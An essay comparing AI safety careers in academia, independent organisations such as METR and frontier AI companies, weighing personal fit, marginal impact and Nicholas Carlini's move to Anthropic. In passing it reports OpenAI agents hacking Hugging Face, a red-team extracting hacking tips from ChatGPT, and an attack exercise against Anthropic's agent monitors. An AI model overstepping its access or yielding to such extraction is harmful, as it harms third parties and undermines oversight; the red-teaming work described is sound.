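# Does it matter whether an AI safety career is spent in academia, an independent organisation or an AI company?

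## The three routes and what is being compared

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. The harm could come from people who misuse the systems, or from systems that pursue aims their developers never intended. Work on unintended aims is called alignment. Most technical research on these problems happens at three kinds of employer. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists them as major AI companies, academia and independent nonprofits.

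People often tell newcomers that these routes are about equally valuable and that they should go wherever the work suits them best. Others think that one route offers far more influence, or does harm, or is short of people. To judge between these views, it helps to know what the jobs are like and what "more valuable" could mean.

In this debate, a frontier AI company is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general models. An independent safety organisation works mainly on AI safety, is usually a nonprofit, and is not part of a university or a frontier AI company.

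### An ordinary job on each route

In academia, professors choose their own research questions, within the limits of what grant-makers will fund, and PhD students agree on theirs with a supervisor. Universities and grants pay their salaries, which are generally lower than in industry. Professors also teach classes and mentor graduate students. Academics don't need a company's approval to publish, but young academics do have to publish. 80,000 Hours estimates that getting into a top machine learning PhD programme already takes a workshop paper and a conference paper.

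Some university research on AI safety requires neither an unreleased model nor a large cluster. At Carnegie Mellon University, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. One of them labelled the papers by hand from titles and abstracts. They used GPT-6 Luna, chosen partly because it was cheap, to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and they put their data and code online. Experiments on big models are harder to do from a university. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says in *Compute Cluster* that the cost of running large models keeps many people outside industry from advanced safety research. It gives researchers free use of a cluster of 80 Nvidia A100s, a chip released in 2020. One person can also be on two routes at once, since Kasirzadeh also lists an affiliation with Google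 DeepMind.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an independent safety organisation. It studies the most advanced AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Most of its funding comes from foundations and individual donors, and a little comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, and says independent funding leaves it free to pursue the research it thinks most promising. However, it relies on the companies it examines for access to their models, and it accepts a large amount of free usage from them.

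That reliance affects what METR can publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Each company received a private report and decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename, so a researcher may well be unable to tell a colleague what she is working on.

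The duties besides research include advising governments, investigating accidents and raising money. METR's *Featured Research* includes an investigation, dated August 2026, of how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, another AI company. In *Quick takes*, a set of short forum posts, METR's founder Beth Barnes called hiring excellent researchers and engineers the central constraint on METR's output, and said that fundraising partly limits hiring because AI companies pay so much.

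At a frontier AI company, the research questions come largely from the company's own models and its plan for making them safe. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two such companies, told 80,000 Hours that this plan is roughly the same everywhere: character training, which tries to give a model good dispositions; scalable oversight, in which models help supervise models as they grow stronger; and a lot of monitoring. A safety researcher at Anthropic will probably work on some part of this plan with the newest models, often before their public release. Investors and customers fund the work. Resources also vary between companies. One commenter on the forum post *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* guessed that Anthropic gives its safety teams much more computing power per researcher than Google DeepMind does, but said they were not sure.

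The companies publish a good deal of safety research, but they decide what comes out and keep most details of unreleased models and internal decisions private. Staff can still speak bluntly about the risk. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Company staff also work on the safety of the company's own operations, which at Anthropic includes writing risk reports and building systems to monitor its internal agents. METR's list for 2026 has a review of one of those reports and an attack exercise against the monitoring systems.

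Government institutes that test or study advanced AI are a fourth route. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute. Its staff come from the intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. Xander Davies, who went there from Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, leads a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. The team recently got hacking tips out of the newest ChatGPT in about six hours and passed the results to OpenAI. Taxpayers fund the institute, which publishes research and works with Britain's national security agencies.

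The institute's access depends on the companies' consent. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. CBS News reported that by September Anthropic had not shared the later Mythos 5.1 with any security body abroad, although OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

The American counterpart also works through voluntary agreements with developers. Its remit covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, as well as opposing foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American technology, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A researcher there works to the government's priorities, which can change when the government changes.

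The forum post about Anthropic and Google DeepMind divides the field differently. It separates "scaling labs", the companies that build ever larger models, from everyone else, and puts the British and American institutes in the same group as METR. It does not mention universities in either group.

### Research leads, contributors and people who move

Every route has research leads and research contributors. A lead proposes projects, manages a team and sets its direction, while a contributor mainly carries out the research. In empirical work, experiments on existing systems, 80,000 Hours says contributors need to be very good programmers and leads need a stronger sense of which questions are worth asking. The vast majority of leads have a PhD. Some leads started as contributors, and the two roles have become less distinct at some large companies. In theoretical work, the mathematics of how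 future systems might behave, most contributor posts are probably at universities, and PhD students hold some of them.

This difference is easily mistaken for a difference between routes. Someone who compares a professor running a group with a junior engineer at Anthropic is comparing roles as well as employers, and 80,000 Hours thinks that leads probably have more impact in general. It would be fairer to compare the professor with a team leader at the company, and the engineer with a doctoral student.

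People also change routes, sometimes several times. Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on theory. He was head of safety at the American government institute from 2024 to 2026. His main job now is leading the Alignment Research Center, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to Christiano's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Christiano still advises the government. He has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, so in his government role he has to stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

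Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he went into government, and he explains the move in *Why I joined AISI*. He has since cofounded Resolution, a research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence. At OpenAI he hired Barnes, who had also worked at DeepMind and later founded METR. Alex Turner went from a doctorate and a postdoctoral post at Berkeley to Google DeepMind, then resigned over its contract with the Pentagon, as he discusses in Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

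In the forum discussion, a commenter cited Christiano, Irving and Barnes as evidence that a job at an AI company does not harm a later career outside. The post's author replied that the worry was about the future, when the public might see former company staff as tainted, for instance after an AI disaster that falls short of extinction. The three are also among the most prominent people in the field, so their careers are weak evidence of how easily an engineer with two years at a company and no public reputation could make the same move.

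### The terms of the comparison

Marginal impact is the difference that one more person on a route makes, as opposed to the average contribution of those already there. If twenty researchers together produce 100 units of useful work and a newcomer raises the total to 102, the average contribution was five units, but the newcomer's marginal impact is two.

The marginal figure is often the lower of the two, because the first people to arrive take the best projects, but it doesn't have to be. One commenter in the same forum discussion suggested that strong safety researchers in one place might bring compounding returns, since they learn from each other and criticise each other's work. Another question in the discussion was whether safety inside a company resembles an O-ring, where one failed part wrecks the whole, or slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer catches some of what the others let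 through. An extra competent person nearly always helps in the Swiss cheese model, but may achieve little in the O-ring model if other parts of the company are weak.

Replaceability is how much of a person's work someone else would have done if that person had not taken the job. If a new hire does ten units of useful work a year and the runner-up would have done eight, the hire adds two units in that job, plus whatever the runner-up does elsewhere.

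Neglectedness is how few people and how little money a kind of work has relative to its importance. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* calls fieldbuilding, which means developing talent and infrastructure for the field, "badly neglected" because many qualified people prefer to do research or other direct work themselves. Neglect is a reason to expect high marginal impact, though people may also be avoiding a kind of work because it produces little of value.

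Career capital means the skills, connections, credentials and savings that let a person do more later. For example, an engineer might build career capital by spending two years at a company learning to run large experiments, then use that skill at a nonprofit.

Personal fit is how well someone would do in a particular job, given their abilities, interests and circumstances, compared with others who might do it. For example, a fast programmer who struggles without regular feedback may do poor work in a PhD, with its long stretches of little supervision, but excellent work on an engineering team.

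### Three questions that run together

Comparing the three routes can mean asking which has done most to reduce AI risk so far, where one more typical person would contribute most, or where a given person would contribute most. People often argue about one of these questions using evidence relevant to another.

The past achievements of each route may not show how much the next hire would achieve there. A defender of the companies might point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which Christiano helped to invent at OpenAI. The same method made ChatGPT possible, so anyone who counts it as a gain for safety also has to judge ChatGPT's effect on safety. Even if the companies deserve all the credit, a few people did that work years ago, when the field was far smaller. The best projects may now be taken, or the earlier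 work may have opened up better ones.

The answer for a typical person depends on marginal impact, replaceability and neglectedness. It matters most to people who advise or fund many others at once. "Typical" needs care, because a route may be short of leads but have more applicants for contributor posts than it can manage.

The best route for a particular person also depends on their fit, their career capital and the offers they have. Someone could believe that independent organisations need people most and still be right to start a PhD, because she is a gifted mathematician with a good supervisor and no offer from a nonprofit. Her choice would not be evidence against her belief. Saying that "it depends on the person" also does not show that the routes are equal for the typical entrant.

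All three questions assume the goal is to reduce AI risk. 80,000 Hours tells readers that they should probably work on something else if they would be a better fit for it, and that another problem may deserve their time if the arguments against worrying about AI are right.

The choice also depends on salary, location and family. According to 80,000 Hours, the median software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area earned $222,000 in 2020. It thinks AI safety researchers may well earn more, even at nonprofits, and guesses that academic posts pay less. A PhD takes four to six years. Most of the jobs are in the Bay Area or London, with some in university cities such as Oxford, Pittsburgh and Boston. Someone whose partner or children cannot move may have only one route available, or may need an employer that allows remote work.

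## The view that the routes are about equal and personal fit should decide

Someone with job offers from a university, METR and Anthropic will often hear that all three are good places to work and that she should take the job she would do best. People who give this advice think that someone who excels at a job achieves far more than someone who is adequate at it, and that nobody has shown one kind of employer to be much better than the others.

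The advice therefore depends on the claims that personal fit matters and that the three routes are about equal. Career guides defend the first claim at some length, but written arguments for the second are much harder to find.

### What the career guides recommend

According to 80,000 Hours, the impact someone could have in technical safety research is "likely primarily determined by your personal fit for the role", whether that role is research lead, research contributor, professor or engineer. It considers fit more important than the general advantage that leads have over contributors.

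80,000 Hours reasons similarly about PhDs. It thinks choosing a path that suits you probably adds more impact than the years of delay take away, partly because the options open to people vary so much, both in the specific jobs they could get and in their fit for them. Because the employer is part of any specific job, it could still matter a great deal under this reasoning.

*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022), on which 80,000 Hours based much of its own guide, focuses on fit because Charlie Rogers-Smith has no strong view about which type of alignment work is most valuable. He mainly has in mind the choice between theory and experiments. He believes most people in the field see good work to do in both, so a newcomer can concentrate on becoming excellent at whichever suits her and form detailed opinions later. He also thinks that great work in policy, security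 or grant-making is probably better than mediocre technical research. He makes an exception for people who could lead research and set good, novel agendas, and reports wide agreement that they should do so.

In *FAQ*, Rohin Shah (2021), who works on safety at Google DeepMind, also divides the field by role, separating research leads from contributors, whom he calls research helpers. In Rogers-Smith's adaptation of these roles, a theoretical lead might work in industry, at a nonprofit, at a university or alone. Rogers-Smith treats the employer as a detail of the job and doesn't rank the options.

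A bolder version of the advice is that the gap between a great fit and a mediocre one outweighs nearly every other difference between two jobs in AI safety. Fit here includes both what a person enjoys and what she is good at. If this view is right, comparing employers is mostly a waste of time. But fit can matter more than the other factors without the routes being equal. A careers adviser can believe that talent matters more to a doctor than the choice between surgery and general practice, and still believe that some hospitals are better than others.

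The guides do distinguish between employers when they discuss particular purposes. 80,000 Hours names Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as probably the top three companies for learning empirical research, but warns in the same passage that working at a leading company carries some risk of doing harm. Rogers-Smith calls academia a generally poor place to learn machine learning engineering, because a student's peers probably won't be excellent engineers and her adviser probably won't invest much in teaching her. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* also suggests that the organisation thinks the choice of employer matters. It answers "it's complicated", because a company job is the best option for some readers, while some company jobs might be extremely harmful.

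### Whether researchers agree that the routes are equal

The agreement between these guides is weaker evidence than it looks, because the guides are not independent and may reflect the views of one group of people. In the forum version of *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith says he copied almost all of his list of roles from Shah. 80,000 Hours then drew on Rogers-Smith, and Shah was one of three people who reviewed its guide.

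A survey would be better evidence, but the closest surveys asked about other things. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 alignment researchers on their personalities, their values and the state of the field. Nearly all of them came through a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people in AI safety. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, METR, Redwood Research and Carnegie Mellon, so all three routes were represented. The seven main findings cover matters such as timelines, political views and promising research directions, and none is about where people should work.

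The survey is still useful here because Berg and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and later asked them to guess what the community as a whole thought of it. The guesses were wrong on several important points. Most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but believed that most of their colleagues did. They thought the community saw safety research and making AI more capable as incompatible, when most of it leaned towards seeing them as compatible. They also overestimated by about two and a half times how much their colleagues valued high intelligence. But they guessed very accurately which research directions their colleagues found promising. So an insider's sense of what everyone thinks might be right or badly wrong, and it is hard to tell which if nobody has measured the belief.

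Earlier surveys did separate people in industry from people in academia. In one, described in *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, respondents said what would help them (89 answers from industry and 31 from academia), what information they were missing and why they did not work on AI safety. These questions were about people's needs. Another survey covered 61 people connected with an introductory course on AI safety. The vast majority planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, and many also mentioned a PhD or another degree. This fits with newcomers keeping several routes open, but doesn't show which they would consider best. The three expert surveys that 80,000 Hours used for its review of company jobs had a narrower subject.

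When researchers talk about the routes, they often disagree. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts about research involving human participants, reports that a policy manager at a nonprofit distrusts much of the evidence from AI companies because they profit from making their models look robust. Another participant suspected the AI safety community of some prejudice against traditional academia, on the grounds that little of the good research had come from there. *AI x-risk reduction*, a post defending its author's choice of academia, calls the arguments for industry good but far from definitive. None of these people sounds indifferent between employers. The apparent consensus that the routes are about equal seems to come from career guides and private advice, and it may just reflect advisers' reluctance to rank employers for someone they have just met.

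### An example with numbers

The advice could be correct even without a consensus. To see what would have to be true, suppose that a person's impact equals a multiplier for the route times their fit for the work there. The multiplier covers everything about the route that would help or hinder any employee, such as access to new models or influence over decisions. The numbers in the table are invented.

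| Route | Route multiplier | Her fit | Impact | Impact if the company multiplier is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Independent safety organisation | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Academia | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With the original multipliers she should choose academia, even though its multiplier is the lowest of the three. If the company's multiplier is above 4 (for example, 10), she should join the company despite fitting in worst there.

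The general rule is that the company is better than academia for her if

company multiplier ÷ academic multiplier > academic fit ÷ company fit.

In the original example the left side is 2 and the right side is 4, so she stays in academia. Her fit decides the choice because it varies more between the two routes than the multipliers do. People can say that fit should decide without believing that the routes are equal, as long as they believe that the routes differ by less than a typical person's fit does. Someone who thinks that company staff have ten times as much influence will reject the advice even if she agrees with the guides about the importance of fit.

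The model treats fit and route as separate, but a person's fit depends partly on the route she takes. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post about jobs at frontier AI companies, argues that competent collaborators speed up a person's work and that mentors speed up her development. If good colleagues at the company tripled her fit there, from 1 to 3, her impact at the original multiplier would be 6, and she should join the company. A bad PhD supervisor could cut her fit for academia just as sharply. Any estimate of fit she makes before starting is a guess about how well she will do in a place where she hasn't worked.

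A multiplier can also be negative. Suppose safety work at some company mainly helps it release dangerous systems sooner, so that the multiplier is −2. A person with a fit of 1 then does 2 units of harm and a person with a fit of 4 does 8, so the most talented people would do the most damage by following their fit. 80,000 Hours treats the risk of doing harm as the most important downside of a career in technical safety research, and notes that some people in the field think others' strategies increase the danger. Fit can decide between jobs only once a person is reasonably confident that all of them do some good.

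### Differences between people and differences between routes

The usual argument for putting fit first is that people on the same route differ far more in impact than the routes differ on average. Rogers-Smith says that impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people or projects account for most of the total. Imagine ten researchers who together produce 100 units of useful work. One produces 60, another 20, and the other eight 2.5 each. The average is 10, but the median researcher produces only 2.5. If every route looks like this, the best academic will achieve far more than a middling company researcher, whatever the multipliers are.

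Safety researchers' contributions seem likely to be very unequal, but neither Rogers-Smith nor 80,000 Hours gives figures, so the size of the effect is a matter of judgement. This kind of inequality has little bearing on the choice of route. Suppose Ana does ten times as much good work as Ben in any setting, and each of them would achieve twice as much at a company as in academia. If Ana achieves 20 units at the company and 10 in academia, Ben achieves 2 and 1. The difference between the two people is much bigger than the difference between the routes, but both of them should join the company. The choice matters more for Ana, because she would lose 10 units by taking the wrong route and Ben would lose only 1.

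Ana needs to know how much her own fit varies between routes. According to Rogers-Smith, empirical research contributors at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an independent safety organisation, all need to be strong programmers with a moderate sense of which questions are worth pursuing and a moderate knowledge of alignment. An engineer who is good at the job in one of these places would probably be good at it in the others. Her fit for a company and for an independent organisation may therefore be nearly equal, in which case the choice depends on the multiplier after all.

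Her fit could differ much more between engineering and a professorship, which involves teaching and supervising as well as research. According to Rogers-Smith, nobody typically tests professors' programming, although they usually need to program well to get through the PhD. So personal fit is a good guide to whether someone should be a professor or an engineer, but it is less helpful to an engineer choosing between Redwood Research and Anthropic.

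If impact is very unequal, it is also harder to assume that the routes are about equally valuable on average. If a few research projects account for most of the progress, and most of those projects need something that only one kind of employer can offer, the average value of working there could be many times higher than elsewhere.

The inequality between people does help the case for fit when someone is deciding what to try. A newcomer with no evidence about her own ability should expect to produce about the average of 10 units, because she might be the person who produces 60, though she is more likely to be one of the eight who produce 2.5. Learning early which of these she is, and in which kind of work, may be worth more to her than a small difference in multipliers. That supports spending one summer in a research group and another at a nonprofit before settling on a route.

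### Whether people even out the routes by moving

A second argument uses an idea from economics. Suppose one more person at a frontier AI company did twice as much good as one more person in academia. People who wanted to reduce AI risk would notice and move to the companies. As the best projects there ran out, each new arrival would add less, and people would stop moving once the next typical entrant could do about as much good on either route.

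For this to happen, people must know which route is better, care about it more than about salary or location, and be able to get in. Each condition is only partly met.

Nobody can count the people in the field, so it is hard to know how crowded each route is. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were doing technical work on existential risks from AI in 2022, but its 90% confidence range for the number of full-time workers ran from 76 to 536. With a sevenfold range for the total, few people could have judged which part of the field was overstaffed. The field is probably much larger now, and newcomers have to judge crowding from things like rejection letters and friends' stories.

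Pay and prestige can keep the routes from being equal. If companies pay much more than universities, some people will join them even when they would do more good elsewhere. The marginal impact of company work could then fall below that of academic work and stay there. The fact that many talented people choose companies may not show that companies are the best employers, because some of those people might have chosen differently at equal salaries.

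Entry is the biggest obstacle. 80,000 Hours warns that technical safety research jobs can be very hard to get because there are too few managers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, had grown about twentyfold in three years, and that getting in was nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Universities also have plenty of applicants. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard's Kempner Institute, told Transformer that safety had become a very hot topic and that academia was "not hurting for students".

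These figures show that people respond quickly when a field looks important. But applicants only change the value of a route once someone hires them. If a company has twenty places for safety researchers and a thousand good applicants, the work of the twenty it hires can remain far more valuable for years than work elsewhere. The rejected applicants take other routes and reduce the marginal impact there, which widens the gap. An offer from a route with few places may therefore be very valuable, though the person who receives it also has to consider how well the runner-up would have done the job.

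So movement probably shrinks very large differences without removing them. It is a good reason to doubt that one route offers a hundred times the impact of another without anyone noticing, but a factor of two or three could remain, and a factor of that size was enough to matter in the example above.

### Whether the routes need one another's work

Some people argue that the routes are about equal because none of them could reduce AI risk alone. A mathematician at a university might design a training method with useful safety properties. An independent organisation might build experiments to test whether it works, and a company would then have to use it on a real model. 80,000 Hours makes the last point about theoretical research in general, noting that an algorithm won't make any system safer if industry never adopts it.

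Several examples illustrate this kind of dependence. According to 80,000 Hours, the research nonprofit FAR AI takes on projects that need too many resources for a university but are not yet ready for industry to commercialise. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that academia may be particularly well suited to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers can improve these techniques without the largest models, and the results make good papers, which academics need. In *Studying People to Study AI*, the policy manager quoted earlier funds student fellowships at universities because they think research on human participants belongs there, where there is ethical oversight and more neutrality. The interviewees broadly thought that the sectors needed to cooperate more.

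One more person may add more on one route than on another, even though it would clearly be a mistake for everyone to work at the same kind of employer. Suppose that every finished safety method requires one unit of work from a company, one from an independent organisation and one from a university. If companies can supply 10 units in a given year, independent organisations 4 and universities 6, the field will finish 4 methods. Another person who adds one unit at an independent organisation raises the total to 5. At a company or a university, that person would add nothing, because their work couldn't be used without another unit from an independent organisation.

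The routes in this example have such unequal marginal value because they depend completely on one another. Real research is more flexible, since a company can run its own evaluations and a professor can borrow computing power. Still, the more the routes depend on one another, the more it matters which of them is short of people, and newcomers can't learn that from their personal fit.

Interdependence does support a weaker version of the advice, aimed at advisers. Someone who counsels thousands of people could do real damage by sending them all to the same place. Telling them to follow their fit will spread them out, but according to their own talents and tastes, which may not match what the field needs. If most young researchers like building things with the newest models, a thousand people following their fit could leave the theory groups empty.

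### Whether anyone knows which research will succeed

The most modest argument for fit rests on uncertainty about which research will work. People in the field disagree strongly about this, and 80,000 Hours tells newcomers that whatever they end up doing, they can probably find someone who thinks it is useless. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* states that research success is difficult to predict. The researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues generally believed that current research was not on track to solve alignment, and that existing agendas did not cover the range of plausible approaches well. If experts can't tell which research matters, a student choosing between employers is unlikely to do better, but she does know something about her own abilities, so perhaps she should decide on that basis.

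This is a sensible way to choose between two research topics that look equally promising. It is less convincing as a way to choose between employers, because some of the differences between them don't depend on which research succeeds. A student can find out whether a job will give her access to unreleased models, whether she may publish without permission and who will supervise her, even if she can't tell whether interpretability or scalable oversight will turn out to be more important. And although prediction is difficult, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* still advises funders and researchers to ask how promising an approach is, whether it brings other benefits and whether it might do harm.

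Being uncertain about the multipliers is also different from believing they are equal. Suppose the person in the example thinks the company's multiplier is equally likely to be 10 or −6. Its safety staff might have great influence at a critical time, or they might mostly make a reckless company look responsible. The average is 2, as in the original table, so academia still wins with 4. But if she learned that the true figure was 10, she would gain 6 units by switching, and if it was −6, she would have avoided serious harm by staying away. She therefore has good reason to keep asking about the routes, talk to people who have left each of them and avoid commitments that would be hard to undo. She would have no such reason if she believed the multipliers were equal.

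The argument from ignorance works best for someone whose estimates are uncertain and close together, and who can't easily improve them. That may describe many students, but not a senior researcher who knows what each employer would let her do.

### Whether people can judge their own fit

Advice to follow personal fit is only useful if people can tell where they fit. People who haven't done a job may be far wrong about how well they would do it. Rogers-Smith warns that very capable people are sometimes insecure about their ability and misjudge how good they could become. People may also not notice that a skill of theirs is unusual because it comes so naturally to them.

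The guides therefore suggest outside checks on personal fit. Google DeepMind once told potential research engineers that it would probably want to interview someone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library, or fix a very serious bug in one, in a few weeks. For theoretical research, 80,000 Hours treats the ability to get into a top ten PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science as a decent sign of fit. The Alignment Research Center was willing to hire people with no research background, and looked for creativity, experience with subjects such as proofs and algorithms, broad mathematical knowledge and a history of thinking hard about alignment. These standards date from about 2022 and 2023, and employers may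 have changed them since.

Checks like these are much better than introspection, but they mostly measure fit for a kind of work. Someone who reproduces a paper in two hundred hours learns that she could be a good research engineer, but not whether she would do better at METR, Anthropic or Carnegie Mellon. To find that out, she would need to spend time in these places, for example as an intern or a research assistant, and even then each stint would show her only one team. 80,000 Hours notes that the quality of a PhD depends on the supervisor and that it can be very hard to tell in advance whether a supervisor is a good choice. It suggests asking the supervisor's current and former students frank questions.

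Rogers-Smith recommends that a candidate ask experienced people for an honest assessment and make it easy for them to give bad news, for example by saying how helpful it would be to learn early that she should switch to something else. This is good advice, because friends and mentors tend to be encouraging. Employers' decisions are also evidence. An offer from a selective team is a fairly strong sign of ability, but a rejection is a weak sign when the programme turns away nearly everyone.

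People also use enjoyment to judge their fit. This makes some sense because someone who likes her work will probably persist and put in more effort. Rogers-Smith thinks enjoyment is especially important in research, but adds that people often come to enjoy things as they master them, and that some suffer at the start because they think they should already be good. 80,000 Hours likewise warns that expertise can take time to build and that enjoyment can follow. A student who dislikes her first three months of programming has therefore learned little about whether she would like it after two years. Early enjoyment can also be misleading, since it may come only from novelty.

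Liking a job is weaker evidence still that the job does any good. In the earlier example, enjoyment may raise a person's fit but not the multiplier. A researcher can be happy and productive on a project that makes no difference to AI risk, or on one that increases it. She might even enjoy the job for reasons that lead her away from important problems. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers were most excited about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave). They suspected that part of the appeal was the chance to make tangible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. That is only their interpretation, and they have an interest in neglected approaches themselves. But most people like work that produces visible results and impresses their colleagues, and a frontier AI company can offer plenty of it whether or not the research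 makes its models safer.

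## The case for working at a frontier AI company

People who recommend working at frontier AI companies think the choice of employer matters a great deal, even for someone with good offers elsewhere. They point out that a handful of companies build the most capable models. If advanced AI causes a catastrophe, one of those models or a successor will probably be involved, so somebody has to make them safe. A safety researcher on staff can work on them directly, with better resources than an outsider has. If her method succeeds, the company can put it straight into a system that millions of people use. She may also have some say in what the company does, and she will learn things useful in later jobs.

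The case for joining a frontier AI company depends on how much better safety work goes inside one, and how much more likely the companies are to use work done there. Their lead in building models isn't enough alone, because a professor can publish a safety method and hope that the companies adopt it.

### What staff have that outsiders lack

In its review of company jobs, 80,000 Hours says safety staff may have stronger models, more computing power, better infrastructure for experiments, more information and stronger collaborators than they would outside a company. Someone who designs safety procedures also has more contact with the people who will follow them.

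Some of what employees learn is mundane. One person had never heard of zero data retention before joining Anthropic. Under this arrangement, a company doesn't store what a customer sends to its model. A safety measure that relies on searching stored conversations would miss those customers. Outsiders could learn such things by talking to staff regularly, but confidentiality makes that difficult.

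An employee of a frontier AI company who suspects that a step in training makes a model deceptive may be able to change that step and test the model again. Outsiders such as METR get some access to the companies' models, but only if the companies agree.

A safety researcher at an AI company also has a shorter path to getting her work used. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes researchers who develop methods, environments and datasets for training Claude, the company's AI model. An academic with an equally good dataset would first have to persuade someone at a company to use it. This advantage is greatest for work that a developer has to build into training, and smaller for a discovery that any company could read about in a paper and apply.

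The argument from influence is weaker, and 80,000 Hours says that changing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there. It thinks that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will in many cases make no difference or could backfire. It does think that a responsible company could influence the whole industry, and gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which tied the development of stronger models to safety measures and seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. That example is now less convincing because, as critics quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* point out, the policy's third version drops Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot show that the risks are under control.

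80,000 Hours published its review in June 2023 and last updated it substantially in August 2024. Later changes seem small, and the review still describes the leading companies as they were in summer 2024. Its judgements of particular companies are therefore more likely to be out of date than its general reasons for joining one.

The argument about career capital applies mainly to people early in their careers. A junior employee's work probably achieves little at first, and she has many years to use what she learns, so skills and connections may matter more than immediate impact. 80,000 Hours thinks that for many people a frontier AI company offers some of the best career capital in AI safety. The argument is weaker if advanced AI arrives soon, because there is less time to use the skills. Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company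 they examine.

### Nicholas Carlini's choice between the three routes

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who specialises in attacks on machine learning systems, considered all three routes before he joined Anthropic in March 2025. Carlini (2025) says in *Career Update* that he spent several months deciding. He could have started a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders and had worked out much of the logistics. He also thought briefly about applying for a faculty post.

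He chose Anthropic mainly for near-term impact. He studies the security of large models, and at a company that trains them he could influence their design before release. He also thought the job suited his strengths. He is better at implementing an idea well than at advising someone else on how to do it, and felt he lacked many of the skills that academic and nonprofit work require. The choice was also easy to reverse. If Anthropic turned out to be terrible, he could leave after two months and only he would be worse off. He would have wanted to give a nonprofit or a university at least two or three years, to avoid wasting donors' money or other people's time.

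Only Carlini's point about near-term impact favours companies for safety researchers in general. His point about his strengths depends on personal fit, and would favour a university for someone who is gifted at supervising students. How easily someone can reverse the decision also varies. Carlini acknowledged that being able to dictate the terms of his own employment was a huge privilege. An engineer whose visa depends on her employer could not leave so easily after two months.

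Carlini was also leaving one frontier AI company for another. He had joined Google Brain in 2018, when he considered it by far the best place for open research, and it later merged into DeepMind. He believed that machine learning security research should be public by default and that scientific papers should be free of promotional language and legalistic hedging. He wrote that DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He had kept publishing only by forcing his papers through regardless of the rules. He had no complaint about his colleagues or immediate managers.

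He therefore spent well over twenty hours questioning people at Anthropic, from cofounders to junior researchers. He concluded that the company kept its work on training and products private but treated safety as research to publish, because safety should not be a competitive advantage. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and didn't know whether anyone else could get the same assurances. He also advised readers never to trust a company completely. A newcomer can also ask many people the same questions, but probably won't have his bargaining position. His experience also suggests that the choice depends on which frontier AI company it is, since he found that he could no longer do his most important work at one and expected to do it at another.

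Carlini initially committed to one year and left open the possibility of then working independently or joining a university, but he stayed. *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*, a June 2026 profile in the Hindustan Times, describes him at Anthropic testing Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. In March he showed a room of security experts how Anthropic's AI had helped him find serious flaws in Linux and in a web-publishing program called Ghost. Two days later he wrote to his colleagues, "I don't think we should release Mythos yet."

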